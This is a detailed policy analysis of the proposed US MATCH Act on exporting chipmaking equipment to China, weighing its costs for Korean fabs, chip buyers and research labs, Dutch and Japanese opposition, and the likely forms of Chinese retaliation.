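Permission to maintain a NAND fab without upgrading it loses value each year. Manufacturers reduce the cost of storage by stacking more layers of memory cells on each wafer, which takes new etching and deposition tools. A fab that cannot add layers makes the same chips while its rivals' costs fall. Samsung and SK Hynix seem to be hurrying to upgrade their NAND plants in China while they can. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reported in August that both were raising equipment spending there through 2027. They have also been testing Chinese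 tools that cost 20–30% less than Western ones, according to the Thai business news site bangkokbiznews (2026).

The MATCH Act would exempt existing foreign-owned fabs from its country-wide controls. Nam (2026), in *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map*, points out that the exemption mentions only "exports", so it may not cover repairs, calibration or software updates. On a literal reading, Samsung could import an immersion scanner for Xi'an, but ASML would need a licence to fix it. The fab must also remain under non-Chinese ownership. If SK Hynix wanted to sell its Dalian plant, a Chinese buyer could not count on getting foreign tools and would pay less for it.

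A country-wide control without such an exemption would be far more damaging. All four fabs use 300 mm wafers, so the Select Committee's proposed rule would cover nearly everything they buy. Industry estimates have put Xi'an at a third or more of Samsung's NAND output and Wuxi at about 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM, too much for either company to replace quickly.

The Korean companies could also gain. Analysts cited in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026) think the bill might help these companies keep their hold on the memory market by slowing the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. With the exemption intact, this gain could well exceed the extra compliance costs.

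### What chip buyers would pay

Anything that helps memory makers by limiting a competitor costs their customers money, and the same is true of mature-node logic. How much depends on how far a control slows Chinese expansion and on whether fabs elsewhere have spare capacity. An illustration, with assumed growth rates:

1. Suppose that the world's mature-node capacity would otherwise grow by 6% a year, with half of the growth in China.
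2. A control that halves China's additions reduces world growth to 4.5% a year. After three years, capacity is about 4% lower than it would have been (1.045³ ÷ 1.06³ ≈ 0.96).
3. If buyers cut their purchases by only 0.5% for each 1% rise in price, prices go up by about 8%.

A car with $600 worth of these chips would then cost about $48 more to make, and a washing machine with $15 worth would cost about $1.20 more. These figures probably overstate the effect of the MATCH Act, which names no tools needed only for older processes. They also assume that fabs outside China are full and do not expand in response. If those fabs have idle machines, prices might hardly change.

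Chip shortages can cost buyers far more than higher chip prices do. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that shortages would cut carmakers' output by 7.7 million vehicles and their revenue by $210 billion that year. In 2025 a dispute over a single maker of simple chips, Nexperia, stopped production at Honda plants in Mexico. Other industries are also at risk. Joris Teer, an analyst at the European Union Institute for Security Studies, lists drones, power grids and medical equipment among the products that need legacy chips.

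A control could make such shortages more likely in the first few years, because it would reduce the spare capacity that buyers can turn to when a fab fails. Later it could make them less likely, if companies outside China built fabs that they would not have built while competing with subsidised Chinese ones.

Chipmakers outside China would welcome the higher prices. In the illustration above, buyers who used to spend $100 would spend about $104 for 4% fewer chips, and the extra money would go to chipmakers that still had capacity. Some would go to companies such as UMC, GlobalFoundries and Infineon, which have had to compete with cheap Chinese output. But Chinese fabs have roughly a third of the world's capacity, so they would collect roughly a third of the extra revenue for as long as their existing machines kept running. A ban on new tools would therefore partly protect the companies it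 was meant to restrain, unless restrictions on servicing also reduced their output.

Memory is the more urgent problem for buyers. Data centres were expected to take 70% of the world's memory chips in 2026, and prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. CSIS warns that CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's machines and that losing new deliveries or servicing would reduce their output. If CXMT made a tenth of the world's DRAM and lost a fifth of its production, world supply would fall by 2%. Much of CXMT's output stays in China, but its customers there would have to bid for Korean and American memory, which would raise prices everywhere.

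Two of the lithography companies, Canon and Nikon, also buy memory and expected higher prices to reduce their profits. Canon, which uses memory in its cameras and printers, expected the increase to cost it about ¥50 billion in 2026, nearly as much as the ¥63 billion of operating profit it forecast for its whole industrial business. Nikon expected a cost of ¥5 billion to ¥10 billion in a year when it forecast a total operating profit of ¥10 billion. AI demand caused these price increases, not export controls, but a control that worsened the shortage could cost either company more through memory prices than through lost sales of lithography tools.

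### Research laboratories

Research laboratories use many of the same machines as fabs. The June text does not exempt universities, so a Chinese university would face a presumption of denial for the molecular beam epitaxy reactors and electron-beam writers that physics and photonics departments use to make experimental devices. A laboratory in China that a Western university helps to run would face the same presumption, because the exemption for foreign owners applies only to company-owned manufacturing sites.

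Laboratories outside China could keep buying tools, but US rules also restrict what they may teach. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempts green-card holders and the results of research that a university intends to publish, but it covers a toolmaker's confidential process recipes. A laboratory that receives such recipes may have to apply for a licence before a Chinese doctoral student can work with them, or keep the student off the project.

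Wider tool controls would not necessarily make this worse. BIS exempted deemed exports, which are releases of technology to foreigners inside the United States, from the main licence requirements it added for advanced tools in 2023, though older national-security controls still apply to some of the same technology. The MATCH Act uses an existing legal definition of "export" that includes deemed exports. However, its country-wide controls cover equipment sent to destinations in China, so they probably would not affect a Chinese student in New York.

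Joint projects with Chinese companies are more likely to be lost. In 2015 imec, a large chip research centre in Belgium, joined SMIC, Huawei and Qualcomm in a Shanghai venture to develop a 14 nm process. SMIC was then far behind the leading chipmakers, and US export controls now class 14 nm as advanced. The case suggests that joint research can pass on production skills as well as published science. Centres that want early access to the newest American and Dutch tools also have strong reasons to avoid Chinese partners, even when the law allows them.

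Research laboratories could pay more for prototypes if Chinese groups left shared production runs. imec, CEA-Leti in France and AIM Photonics in New York State put photonic designs from many users on the same wafer, so a university pays for only a small part of a run. If 20 groups share a run that costs €500,000, each pays €25,000. If three Chinese groups drop out and nobody replaces them, the others each pay about €29,400, or 18% more. A tool control would not require the Chinese groups to leave, because they receive finished chips and never the machines. A centre might still exclude them if it decided that checking every design and customer was too much trouble, but that is conjecture.

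Some quantitative evidence suggests that political pressure can disrupt research, though it comes from a different field and policy. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), Jia, Roberts and colleagues studied American medical researchers after the National Institutes of Health began investigating undisclosed foreign ties in 2018. Researchers who had previously worked with colleagues in China became less productive than similar ones who had not. Those investigations threatened people's careers, so a licence requirement for equipment would probably have a weaker effect.

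Some laboratories might save money. Universities often buy second-hand tools, and Chinese fabs have been eager bidders for them. If export controls kept those bidders out of the market, a university in Europe or the United States could pay less for an older scanner or etcher.

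## What would wider controls cost in relations with allies?

No American company competes with ASML, Canon and Nikon in lithography scanners. The United States can keep these scanners out of China only if the Dutch and Japanese governments agree, or if it claims authority over companies in those countries. American companies do make etching and deposition tools, but a US ban achieves little if Tokyo Electron can fill the orders that Lam Research and Applied Materials turn down.

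Washington also needs its allies' help to enforce the controls. Dutch and Japanese customs officers see the shipments, and their licensing officials can demand company records. American investigators can do that work in Veldhoven or Tokyo only with the host government's consent. The foreign direct product rule gives the United States a legal claim over these tools, but it doesn't require allied governments to help enforce that claim.

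### What the two governments have agreed to

The Netherlands and Japan joined the American controls reluctantly. In early 2023 a Dutch minister warned that the Netherlands would not summarily accept the new restrictions, as Silicon UK's *Dutch Minister Queries Compliance Over US Chinese Export Controls* reported. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, spoke only of "gradual progress" towards alignment, which the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington took as a diplomatic way of disagreeing. The two countries still reached an informal deal with the United States by the end of that January. The three governments never published its terms, so outsiders cannot check later complaints that one side broke it.

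Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of tool that summer, and the Netherlands did the same for newer immersion scanners that autumn. Japan has since added other items, including electron microscopes used to image chips. The Dutch list grew in response to American moves. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of two older immersion models to match restrictions that the United States had imposed unilaterally the year before, according to a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post. The following April it added certain measurement and inspection tools. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* describes that step as a way to have ASML apply to The Hague for licences instead of Washington.

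This history offers supporters of the MATCH Act some encouragement. The Netherlands has twice objected to American pressure and then adopted much of what Washington wanted, partly to regain control of the licensing. Servicing is the exception. Fortune (2024) reported that Washington was pressing the Dutch to stop ASML from repairing machines in China, but more than two years later, both allies still allow their companies to do this work.

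### Can the allies go beyond the Wassenaar list?

In 2023, both governments restricted tools that the Wassenaar Arrangement does not list, so CSIS's claim that they cannot is wrong as a matter of law.

Article 9 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation lets a member state require a licence for an unlisted item, or ban its export, "for reasons of public security" or human rights. The state must notify the Commission and the other members. The Dutch government used this power for its 2023 rule, which it issued as a ministerial regulation rather than a new act of parliament. In some cases, Article 10 lets member states apply another member's national list to their own exporters. In 2025, the Commission added several kinds of chip equipment to the EU-wide list, although the Wassenaar Arrangement had not formally adopted those controls.

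Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets the government require licences for goods that could endanger international peace and security. The trade ministry added the 23 types of tool by amending an ordinance. The rule applies to exports worldwide, with simpler procedures for 42 friendly countries and regions, and does not name China as its target.

These powers have limits. A Dutch minister has to justify a control on security grounds, and fear of Chinese competition in car chips would be a weak justification. Dutch officials judge licence applications case by case, so a standing presumption of denial for one country would change the system more than a longer list of tools. The legal basis for restricting servicing is weaker still. A government can require export licences for spare parts, software and technical data, but EU law controls hands-on technical help mainly when it could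 contribute to weapons or other military uses.

CSIS is more convincing about the time and political effort involved. The Netherlands took 177 days to go from announcing its 2023 controls to enforcing them, and Japan took 114. Counting from the informal deal in late January, they took about 217 and 177 days. Although both governments had already agreed to act, they would have missed a 150-day deadline that started with the deal, but met a 240-day one.

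The United States would also have fewer experienced negotiators. According to CSIS, BIS has lost many long-serving staff, including some who negotiated earlier agreements, and has cut back its contact with foreign governments. The European Commission cannot make the decision for the Dutch, because member states still run their own licensing and the EU has no central enforcement agency like BIS. The United States therefore has to reach a deal with each country separately, and each country faces Chinese retaliation largely on its own.

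### The dispute over the MATCH Act

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in written answers in May 2026 that the Netherlands had complained to Congress and the US government about the bill, particularly its reach beyond American borders, the South China Morning Post reported. IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026) also identified maintenance of ASML's machines in China as a central point of disagreement.

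In June Sjoerdsma took the complaint to Washington, where he met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress (Sterling and Alper, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*). That month the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains. The Dutch government hoped that membership would persuade Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary (Darroch 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*).

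The lobbying, in which the Dutch royal family took part, seemed for a while to be enough to stop the bill. In the CEPA article *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, Reiners (2026) judged that the bill had looked unlikely to pass until November, when a scandal over Nvidia and chip smuggling strengthened those in Congress who wanted tighter controls.

The Dutch government then hardened its tone. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, the foreign ministry told Politico that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, added that the cabinet was working with Brussels and preparing for the bill to pass.

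EU trade ministers discussed the Match Act on 30 November. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch opposition to it, according to a Politico report relayed by Xinhua. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination on an equal footing. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, joined by video. The Dutch minister, Sjoerdsma, told him that their countries' cooperation on export controls was world-class and that they should not put it at risk, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act* (2026). Sjoerdsma had the impression that Greer wanted a careful discussion, but the decision is up to Congress.

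On 4 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, said the cabinet would write to Congress, as the lower house of the Dutch parliament had already done (Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026)). Three days later, with a vote expected that month, Sjoerdsma was cutting short a visit to Qatar to spend two days in Washington. "The Netherlands cannot accept this law coming into effect," he said.

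Europeans and Americans are partly arguing about different things in this dispute. Šefčovič called the EU's controls "effective" and insisted there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). He may be right if leakage means smuggling, but Congress objects mainly to sales and repairs that Dutch law permits, which better European enforcement would not stop.

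The bill would hurt the Dutch economy less than some of the rhetoric suggests. Nicole Maes, a Dutch lawmaker, called it disastrous for ASML and therefore for the Dutch economy. In the middle case worked out earlier, ASML would lose about €2.7 billion of revenue a year, equal to roughly 0.2% of Dutch GDP, and part of that loss would fall on foreign suppliers and shareholders. The Dutch have a stronger case when they object to another country deciding their export policy, because a country that accepts one foreign deadline can expect others.

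### How Europe could respond

EU ministers have discussed how to respond if the US MATCH Act becomes law. Sjoerdsma would not name the measures, but he called a joint European response very important. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that preparations in Brussels could lead to a new transatlantic trade confrontation. Two existing EU laws would suit such a response.

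The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws, and the Commission can add laws to the list. If it added the MATCH Act, ASML could not comply with both EU and American law. The statute has a poor record of preventing compliance with US sanctions. In 2018 the EU extended it to renewed US sanctions on Iran, but the French oil company Total left Iran anyway because it could not risk its American business. ASML depends at least as much on the United States, since its light sources come from its subsidiary in California and American chipmakers are among its main customers.

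The EU's anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, lets it retaliate when a foreign government uses trade measures to force a policy choice on a member state. The MATCH Act comes close to that description because it would impose American controls on allies that did not adopt matching ones by a deadline. Retaliation could include tariffs or limits on American service companies. But the process is slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and member governments then have about two months to decide by qualified majority whether coercion exists. The EU holds talks with the other government and adopts any countermeasures only after that decision. Even if the EU opened a case on the day the bill became law, a 150-day deadline would probably expire before any countermeasure took effect.

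Germany and France can support a Dutch protest without giving anything up, but it is uncertain whether they would risk a trade conflict for ASML. A gradual loss of goodwill is more likely. Reiners expects American pressure to strengthen anti-American and pro-Chinese politicians in Europe, just as the EU is preparing tougher trade measures against China. Other governments may also notice that the Netherlands joined Pax Silica to avoid new restrictions and may face them within months anyway.

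### Japan's position

The Japanese government has said far less in public than the Dutch, and seems not to have taken a position on the bill. It has reasons to keep quiet. Although Tokyo Electron would lose its sales to restricted Chinese fabs, the ban on immersion scanners would barely affect Canon and would reduce Nikon's sales by only a few machines a year. Japan also relies on the United States for its defence.

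Japan's relations with China have been strained since November 2025, when the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan might intervene militarily if China attacked Taiwan. Chinese trade measures since then include deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of a Japanese chipmaking gas (Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*). A new Japanese control on tools would risk more such measures. Japan's government might prefer an American law to a voluntary agreement, because it could then tell China that it had no choice. This is speculation, and the opposite is also possible, since CSIS thinks that President Trump's recent comments about Japan have made closer cooperation harder to justify to Japanese voters.

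If Japan complied and the Netherlands did not, the Dutch would lose their best argument, that no ally would accept the bill's requirements.

### The supporters' reply

Supporters answer that Washington has already tried persuasion. American negotiators have been asking allies for matching controls since 2022, with partial success. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, presents the bill as a sign that Congress has concluded the grace period is over.

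They also consider the present arrangement unfair. US rules bar Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing tools in advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still service tools there. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that non-American toolmakers sold more to restricted Chinese companies as American rules tightened. In 2024 the three American companies made only 16% of the five largest toolmakers' sales to already restricted customers.

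These numbers support the security argument better than the fairness argument. Restricted companies kept getting tools, which is a failure of the controls. But ASML made most of those sales, and American toolmakers lost little from them because they don't make scanners. Only Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion came largely from markets where the American companies compete. Winning all of those orders would have raised the American companies' combined revenue by a little over 2%, and the actual gain would have been smaller because they don't make the coating machines in which Tokyo Electron specialises.

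ChinaTalk says that servicing tools in China can account for as much as 25% of an allied company's income. That figure is much too high for ASML, which got about 5% of its 2024 sales from servicing tools there.

The fairness argument also looks different to the Dutch government. A rule that stops everyone from selling immersion scanners is equal on paper, but almost the entire loss falls on one Dutch company. The United States could make the arrangement more even by offering something in return. The Senate bill emphasizes positive incentives more than the House bill does, but neither commits the United States to compensating an ally for lost sales.

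### The 1982 pipeline dispute

The United States has tried to impose an export ban on unwilling European allies before. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to those companies' foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that built turbines under American licences, even where they had already signed contracts. The United States claimed authority over foreign goods because they contained American technology, as it does under the foreign direct product rule.

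The allies refused. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid companies to comply, and France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texan company, to ship its compressors. Washington cut off Dresser France and several other companies from American goods. In September, a court in The Hague found no basis in international law for the American claim of jurisdiction and ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of another Texan company, to deliver seismic instruments that the ban covered. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, citing an allied agreement to review trade with the Soviet Union. Gas began to flow through the pipeline to Western Europe in 1984.

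ChinaTalk raises this precedent but doubts that it applies. It correctly notes that allies had little warning in 1982, whereas the MATCH Act follows years of talks. ChinaTalk also argues that the Netherlands and Japan have implicitly accepted American jurisdiction by letting Washington use it against smuggling through third countries. This goes too far, because both governments bargained for their own exports to be exempt from the rule.

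A third difference is what the allies stand to lose. In 1982 European leaders considered the pipeline vital to their energy security, while the MATCH Act threatens the income of particular companies. ChinaTalk is right about the direct losses, but China could retaliate against whole industries. After the Dutch government intervened in the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, a move CSIS links partly to American pressure, China's response disrupted car production abroad.

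ChinaTalk expects the allies to get over the bill because they have put up with worse, including American threats to annex Greenland and leave NATO. CSIS, looking at similar events, concludes that each one makes it harder for a Dutch or Japanese politician to defend a concession to Washington. ChinaTalk is probably right that the alliance would survive a single bill, but the CSIS argument is more convincing about the many years of cooperation that wider controls would need.

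Other differences matter at least as much. Reagan could withdraw his order on his own, whereas repealing a statute would take Congress. Reiners notes that the White House could apply the law gently, but ASML would still be exposed to a stricter administration later. ASML would also probably behave differently from the companies Reagan targeted. It depends so heavily on American parts and customers that it would be likely to comply even if the Dutch government told it not to. If it didn't, fines would be a more credible threat than cutting it off, as Washington did to Dresser France, because the chipmakers that supply America's AI industry need ASML's machines.

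The bill is harder to defend to allies because the United States would be asking them to give up sales while keeping some of its own, as it did under Reagan. He ended an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, and Europeans resented having to give up their exports while American farmers kept theirs. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell some fairly powerful AI chips to China. A Dutch minister can reasonably ask why ASML should stop selling China machines that might one day make such chips if an American company may sell the chips themselves.

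### Why mature-node tools are harder to agree on

The allies have accepted controls most readily where the military case was clear and the cost was low. EUV scanners met both conditions because they make the most advanced processors, ASML had never delivered one to China, and other customers bought every machine it could build. The military case for controlling tools for car chips and display drivers is not clear, and the cost would be high because these tools account for at least half of the toolmakers' Chinese business.

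Mature-node tools have more suppliers than EUV scanners, which gives each government a reason to wait for the others to act. Suppose that companies in three countries each sell $1 billion of a certain etching tool to China every year. If two of the governments ban the sales, companies in the third can sell up to $3 billion a year. The gain from staying out rises as more countries join. A ban on EUV scanners needed only Dutch cooperation, but a ban on older etching and deposition tools would need Japan, South Korea and several European states, and Chinese toolmakers could still take some of the market.

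Europe and the United States also want different things from China policy. Reiners describes the European approach as defensive: governments worry about Chinese overcapacity and dependence on Chinese suppliers, but they do not want to hold back China's AI industry and even benefit from its competition with American laboratories. European governments do have a reason to act on mature-node chips, because Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics compete with subsidised Chinese fabs, but they can protect these companies with tariffs on Chinese chips. Tariffs would not directly deprive ASML of its Chinese customers, and governments would not have to argue that a washing-machine chip threatens public security.

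## How could China retaliate?

Allied governments also have to consider how China would retaliate if they adopted the controls. China could cut off materials and cheap components that foreign manufacturers cannot replace quickly, or restrict sales by the many foreign companies that depend on Chinese customers. Beijing has used both kinds of pressure since 2023.

China's legal powers to retaliate have grown too. The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment* describes regulations from April 2026 that combine China's trade weapons in one supply-chain security framework, run by more than 15 agencies. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) describes other regulations from that month, which authorise countermeasures against foreign laws that unlawfully apply outside their own countries. Beijing could easily apply that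 description to the MATCH Act.

### Licences for minerals

China usually retaliates by requiring export licences. An exporter has to tell the commerce ministry who the buyer is and what the material is for, and the ministry can approve the sale, refuse it or delay its decision. A delay can do as much harm as a refusal, because many manufacturers hold only a few weeks' stock.

China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium in August 2023. Gallium is used in radio chips and LEDs, and germanium in infrared lenses, optical fibre and the detectors on photonic chips. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and it kept the ban in force for about eleven months. The price of germanium rose from a little over $1,000 a kilogram at the start of 2023 to almost $5,000 by September 2025, according to the price-reporting agency Fastmarkets.

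The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a total Chinese export ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%. A ban aimed only at the United States should cost less, because traders can send material through other countries. In the first five months of China's antimony ban, the United States imported more antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico than in the previous three years combined.

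China could also retaliate by restricting exports of indium phosphide, the usual material for lasers in photonics. In February 2025 China began requiring export licences for the material. AXT, a Californian company that makes its wafers in Beijing, sold about $4 million of indium phosphide in the second quarter of 2025, while it waited for licences, and about $13 million in the third, after some had arrived.

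Rare earths give China the most leverage. These 17 metals go into strong magnets, among other things, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began requiring licences to export seven of them. Its magnet exports in May were 74% lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week. Exports had recovered by August.

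The shortage of yttrium lasted longer. Toolmakers use yttrium oxide to line the chambers of etching machines. By November 2025, its European price had risen more than fortyfold since January, according to the price-reporting agency Argus. The United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, so China gives up little revenue by withholding them.

### Chips and foreign companies

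China has never put a general limit on exports of mature-node chips. A limit would hurt its own fabs, which need foreign customers to fill their new capacity, and would confirm Western warnings about dependence on Chinese chips. Blocking exports from one important supplier would harm China less, as the Nexperia case below shows. China could also withhold optical transceivers, which Western data centres would struggle to replace.

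Foreign companies in China are easier targets. In May 2023 Chinese regulators told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, the American memory maker. Micron estimated that this put at risk about half of its sales to Chinese companies, or more than a tenth of its worldwide revenue. By October 2025 it was preparing to stop selling server memory to data centres in China, Reuters reported.

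Chinese regulators can also withhold approval of mergers. Applied Materials abandoned its purchase of the Japanese toolmaker Kokusai Electric in 2021 because Chinese approval had not come in time, and paid a $154 million termination fee.

### Autumn 2025: the ownership rule and Nexperia

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its export restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. Until then a US listing had covered only the company it named. The new rule also covered any company in which listed companies held at least 50%, counting indirect stakes and adding the stakes together. If one listed company owned 30% of a firm and another owned 25%, the firm came under the same restrictions as its listed owners. An exporter who could not work out the ownership needed a licence.

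One company it covered was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips such as diodes and transistors. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. On 30 September the Dutch economy minister invoked a 1952 law that let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for a year. A Dutch court then suspended its chief executive, Wingtech's founder. The government said he had been moving technology and assets out of Europe. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that he would probably have to leave for Nexperia to escape US restrictions. CSIS is therefore right to call American pressure a partial cause.

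On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary and its subcontractors from exporting. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain but sends about 70% of its chips to China for packaging, so the order also blocked chips made in Europe. The chips cost only a few cents each, but carmakers use them by the hundred and could not switch suppliers quickly. Honda stopped production in Mexico and cut it in the United States and Canada. It later put the cost at ¥150 billion (about $1 billion), roughly half of Nexperia's annual sales of about $2 billion.

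China began granting exemptions in early November, about five weeks after the block began, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. The shortage outlasted the block because the company's Dutch and Chinese halves were by then in dispute, and the Dutch half had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant. Honda had to halt production again around the new year, this time in Japan and China.

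### The rare-earth controls and the truce

On 9 October, ten days after the ownership rule, China announced its widest rare-earth controls so far. They added five elements to the seven that already required export licences, and also covered refining technology and some battery and graphite materials. For the first time, the controls applied to foreign-made goods. A magnet made in Germany would have needed a Chinese licence for export if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of its value.

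Chinese officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the material was for logic chips at 14 nm or below, memory with at least 256 layers, or the tools to make either. That would have affected the toolmakers directly, because lithography scanners use strong magnets to move the wafer.

President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. He and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to suspend the new measures for a year. China paused the October controls and, soon afterwards, the ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The United States paused the ownership rule and lowered some tariffs.

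Six weeks after issuing a rule on security grounds, the US government put it aside in a deal in which China gave up rare-earth controls that had mostly not yet taken effect. This is the best evidence that Chinese retaliation works, but the deal also covered tariffs, so the rare-earth threat may not have been the only reason the US put the rule aside.

The truce left the April 2025 licence requirements in place. The Next Web describes them as partly suspended, but Global Rift reports that exporters still need a licence for each case. China agreed to issue broader licences to some customers, which may explain the difference. In September 2026, American officials were still complaining about slow rare-earth deliveries, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

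### What happened in November 2026

The two governments extended the truce by only two months. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the extension around the time of Xi's visit to the White House on 24 September, and both sides carried it out on 9 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended its suspension of the ownership rule, due to end that day, to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China extended its pause on the October rare-earth controls to the same date. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) adds that China extended by two months its suspension of a ban on exporting dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) to 16 American organisations.

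China's suspension of the minerals ban has a separate end date, 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The ban on sales to American military users was never suspended, Global Times reports in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

These short extensions make retaliation easier because China would not have to announce anything new. Its controls return in January unless it acts to stop them. The American ownership rule also returns by default, so if one side let its suspension lapse, the other probably would too.

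### What Beijing has said and done about the MATCH Act

So far China has responded to the bill only with statements. Three days after the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in April, China's commerce ministry promised to "decisively take necessary measures" if it became law (MOFCOM's *House Foreign Affairs Committee's Passage of the MATCH Act and Other Bills*). The criticism sharpened in May as Trump arrived in Beijing for a summit, according to The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing*. In July Chow quoted the Chinese embassy in Washington warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains.

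Beijing has also been courting America's allies. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that his priority was to make sure the bill did not pass. 观察者网's *荷兰外相在华表态：美国对中国这么干，我们会阻止* (2026), a Chinese report on the visit, notes that China's foreign ministry has repeatedly urged other countries to resist American coercion. China has a reason not to punish the Netherlands while the Dutch are lobbying against the bill.

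China has acted on some similar threats but not others. On 30 July 2026 the commerce ministry said it would "resolutely retaliate" over an American import ban on new Chinese robots and power inverters, Hiru News reported. The next day the United States put more than 40 Chinese organisations on a forced-labour list. China responded on 5 August with export controls on drones and their parts, penalties on several American organisations and a security investigation into imported office printers and copiers. In Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就对美国联邦通信委员会、美国土安全部系列涉华消极措施实施反制答记者问* (2026), the ministry called this response restrained on the whole and threatened to do more if the United States took new measures.

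In November the ministry threatened countermeasures against the new US rule on remote access to AI chips (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A week later it extended the suspension of the minerals ban.

The November summit in Shenzhen helps to explain the restraint. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that it produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology, but both leaders wanted to keep talking. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that Trump was "Xi's best option" and that China needed to stop the spiral of new export controls. If Congress passed the MATCH Act in December, China would have to decide within weeks whether to renew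 its suspensions. If the bill were delayed until 2027, as IO+ reported it might be, China could use the January deadline to warn Congress.

### Does it matter that Congress would be acting?

ChinaTalk argues that China might retaliate less against an act of Congress than against a presidential order. Retaliation is partly a bargaining tool, and a president cannot bargain away a statute. The president can also blame Congress and keep negotiating. Bessent has said he finds it useful to refer things "to the Hill" in talks with China.

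ChinaTalk cites two earlier laws. The Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974 denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration, and ChinaTalk says it caused minimal backlash because it came from Congress. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 kept American arms sales to Taiwan going after President Carter ended formal relations, which made the sales non-negotiable.

Neither the Jackson–Vanik amendment nor US arms sales to Taiwan fits well as an example. The Soviet Union responded to the amendment in January 1975 by cancelling its 1972 trade agreement with the United States, and Jewish emigration fell from about 20,600 in 1974 to 13,200 in 1975. China kept pressing the United States over the arms sales, and in 1982 President Reagan agreed to reduce them gradually.

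More recent cases support the same conclusion. In 2019, five days after Trump signed a law supporting protesters in Hong Kong, China suspended visits there by American warships and announced sanctions on several American organisations. The forced-labour list that helped trigger the August 2026 measures is also based on an act of Congress, although officials choose the names on it.

ChinaTalk acknowledges that the administration could enforce the law leniently and that China might not care who passed it. The June text leaves a lot to negotiate, including licences for servicing, exceptions to the presumption of denial and the extra time for allies. China could therefore retaliate to win lenient enforcement even if it had no hope of repeal. China's restraint in the past month only weakly supports ChinaTalk's theory, because the remote-access rule came from the administration and China has still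 held back.

### How likely is retaliation?

China has responded to most large expansions of chip controls, and usually within days:

| Measure | Chinese response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| US chip and tool rule, 7 October 2022 | Complaint to the World Trade Organization | 66 days |
| Dutch scanner rule, published 30 June 2023 | Gallium and germanium licences | 3 days |
| US update, 17 October 2023 | Graphite licences | 3 days |
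| US tool rule, 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | 1 day |
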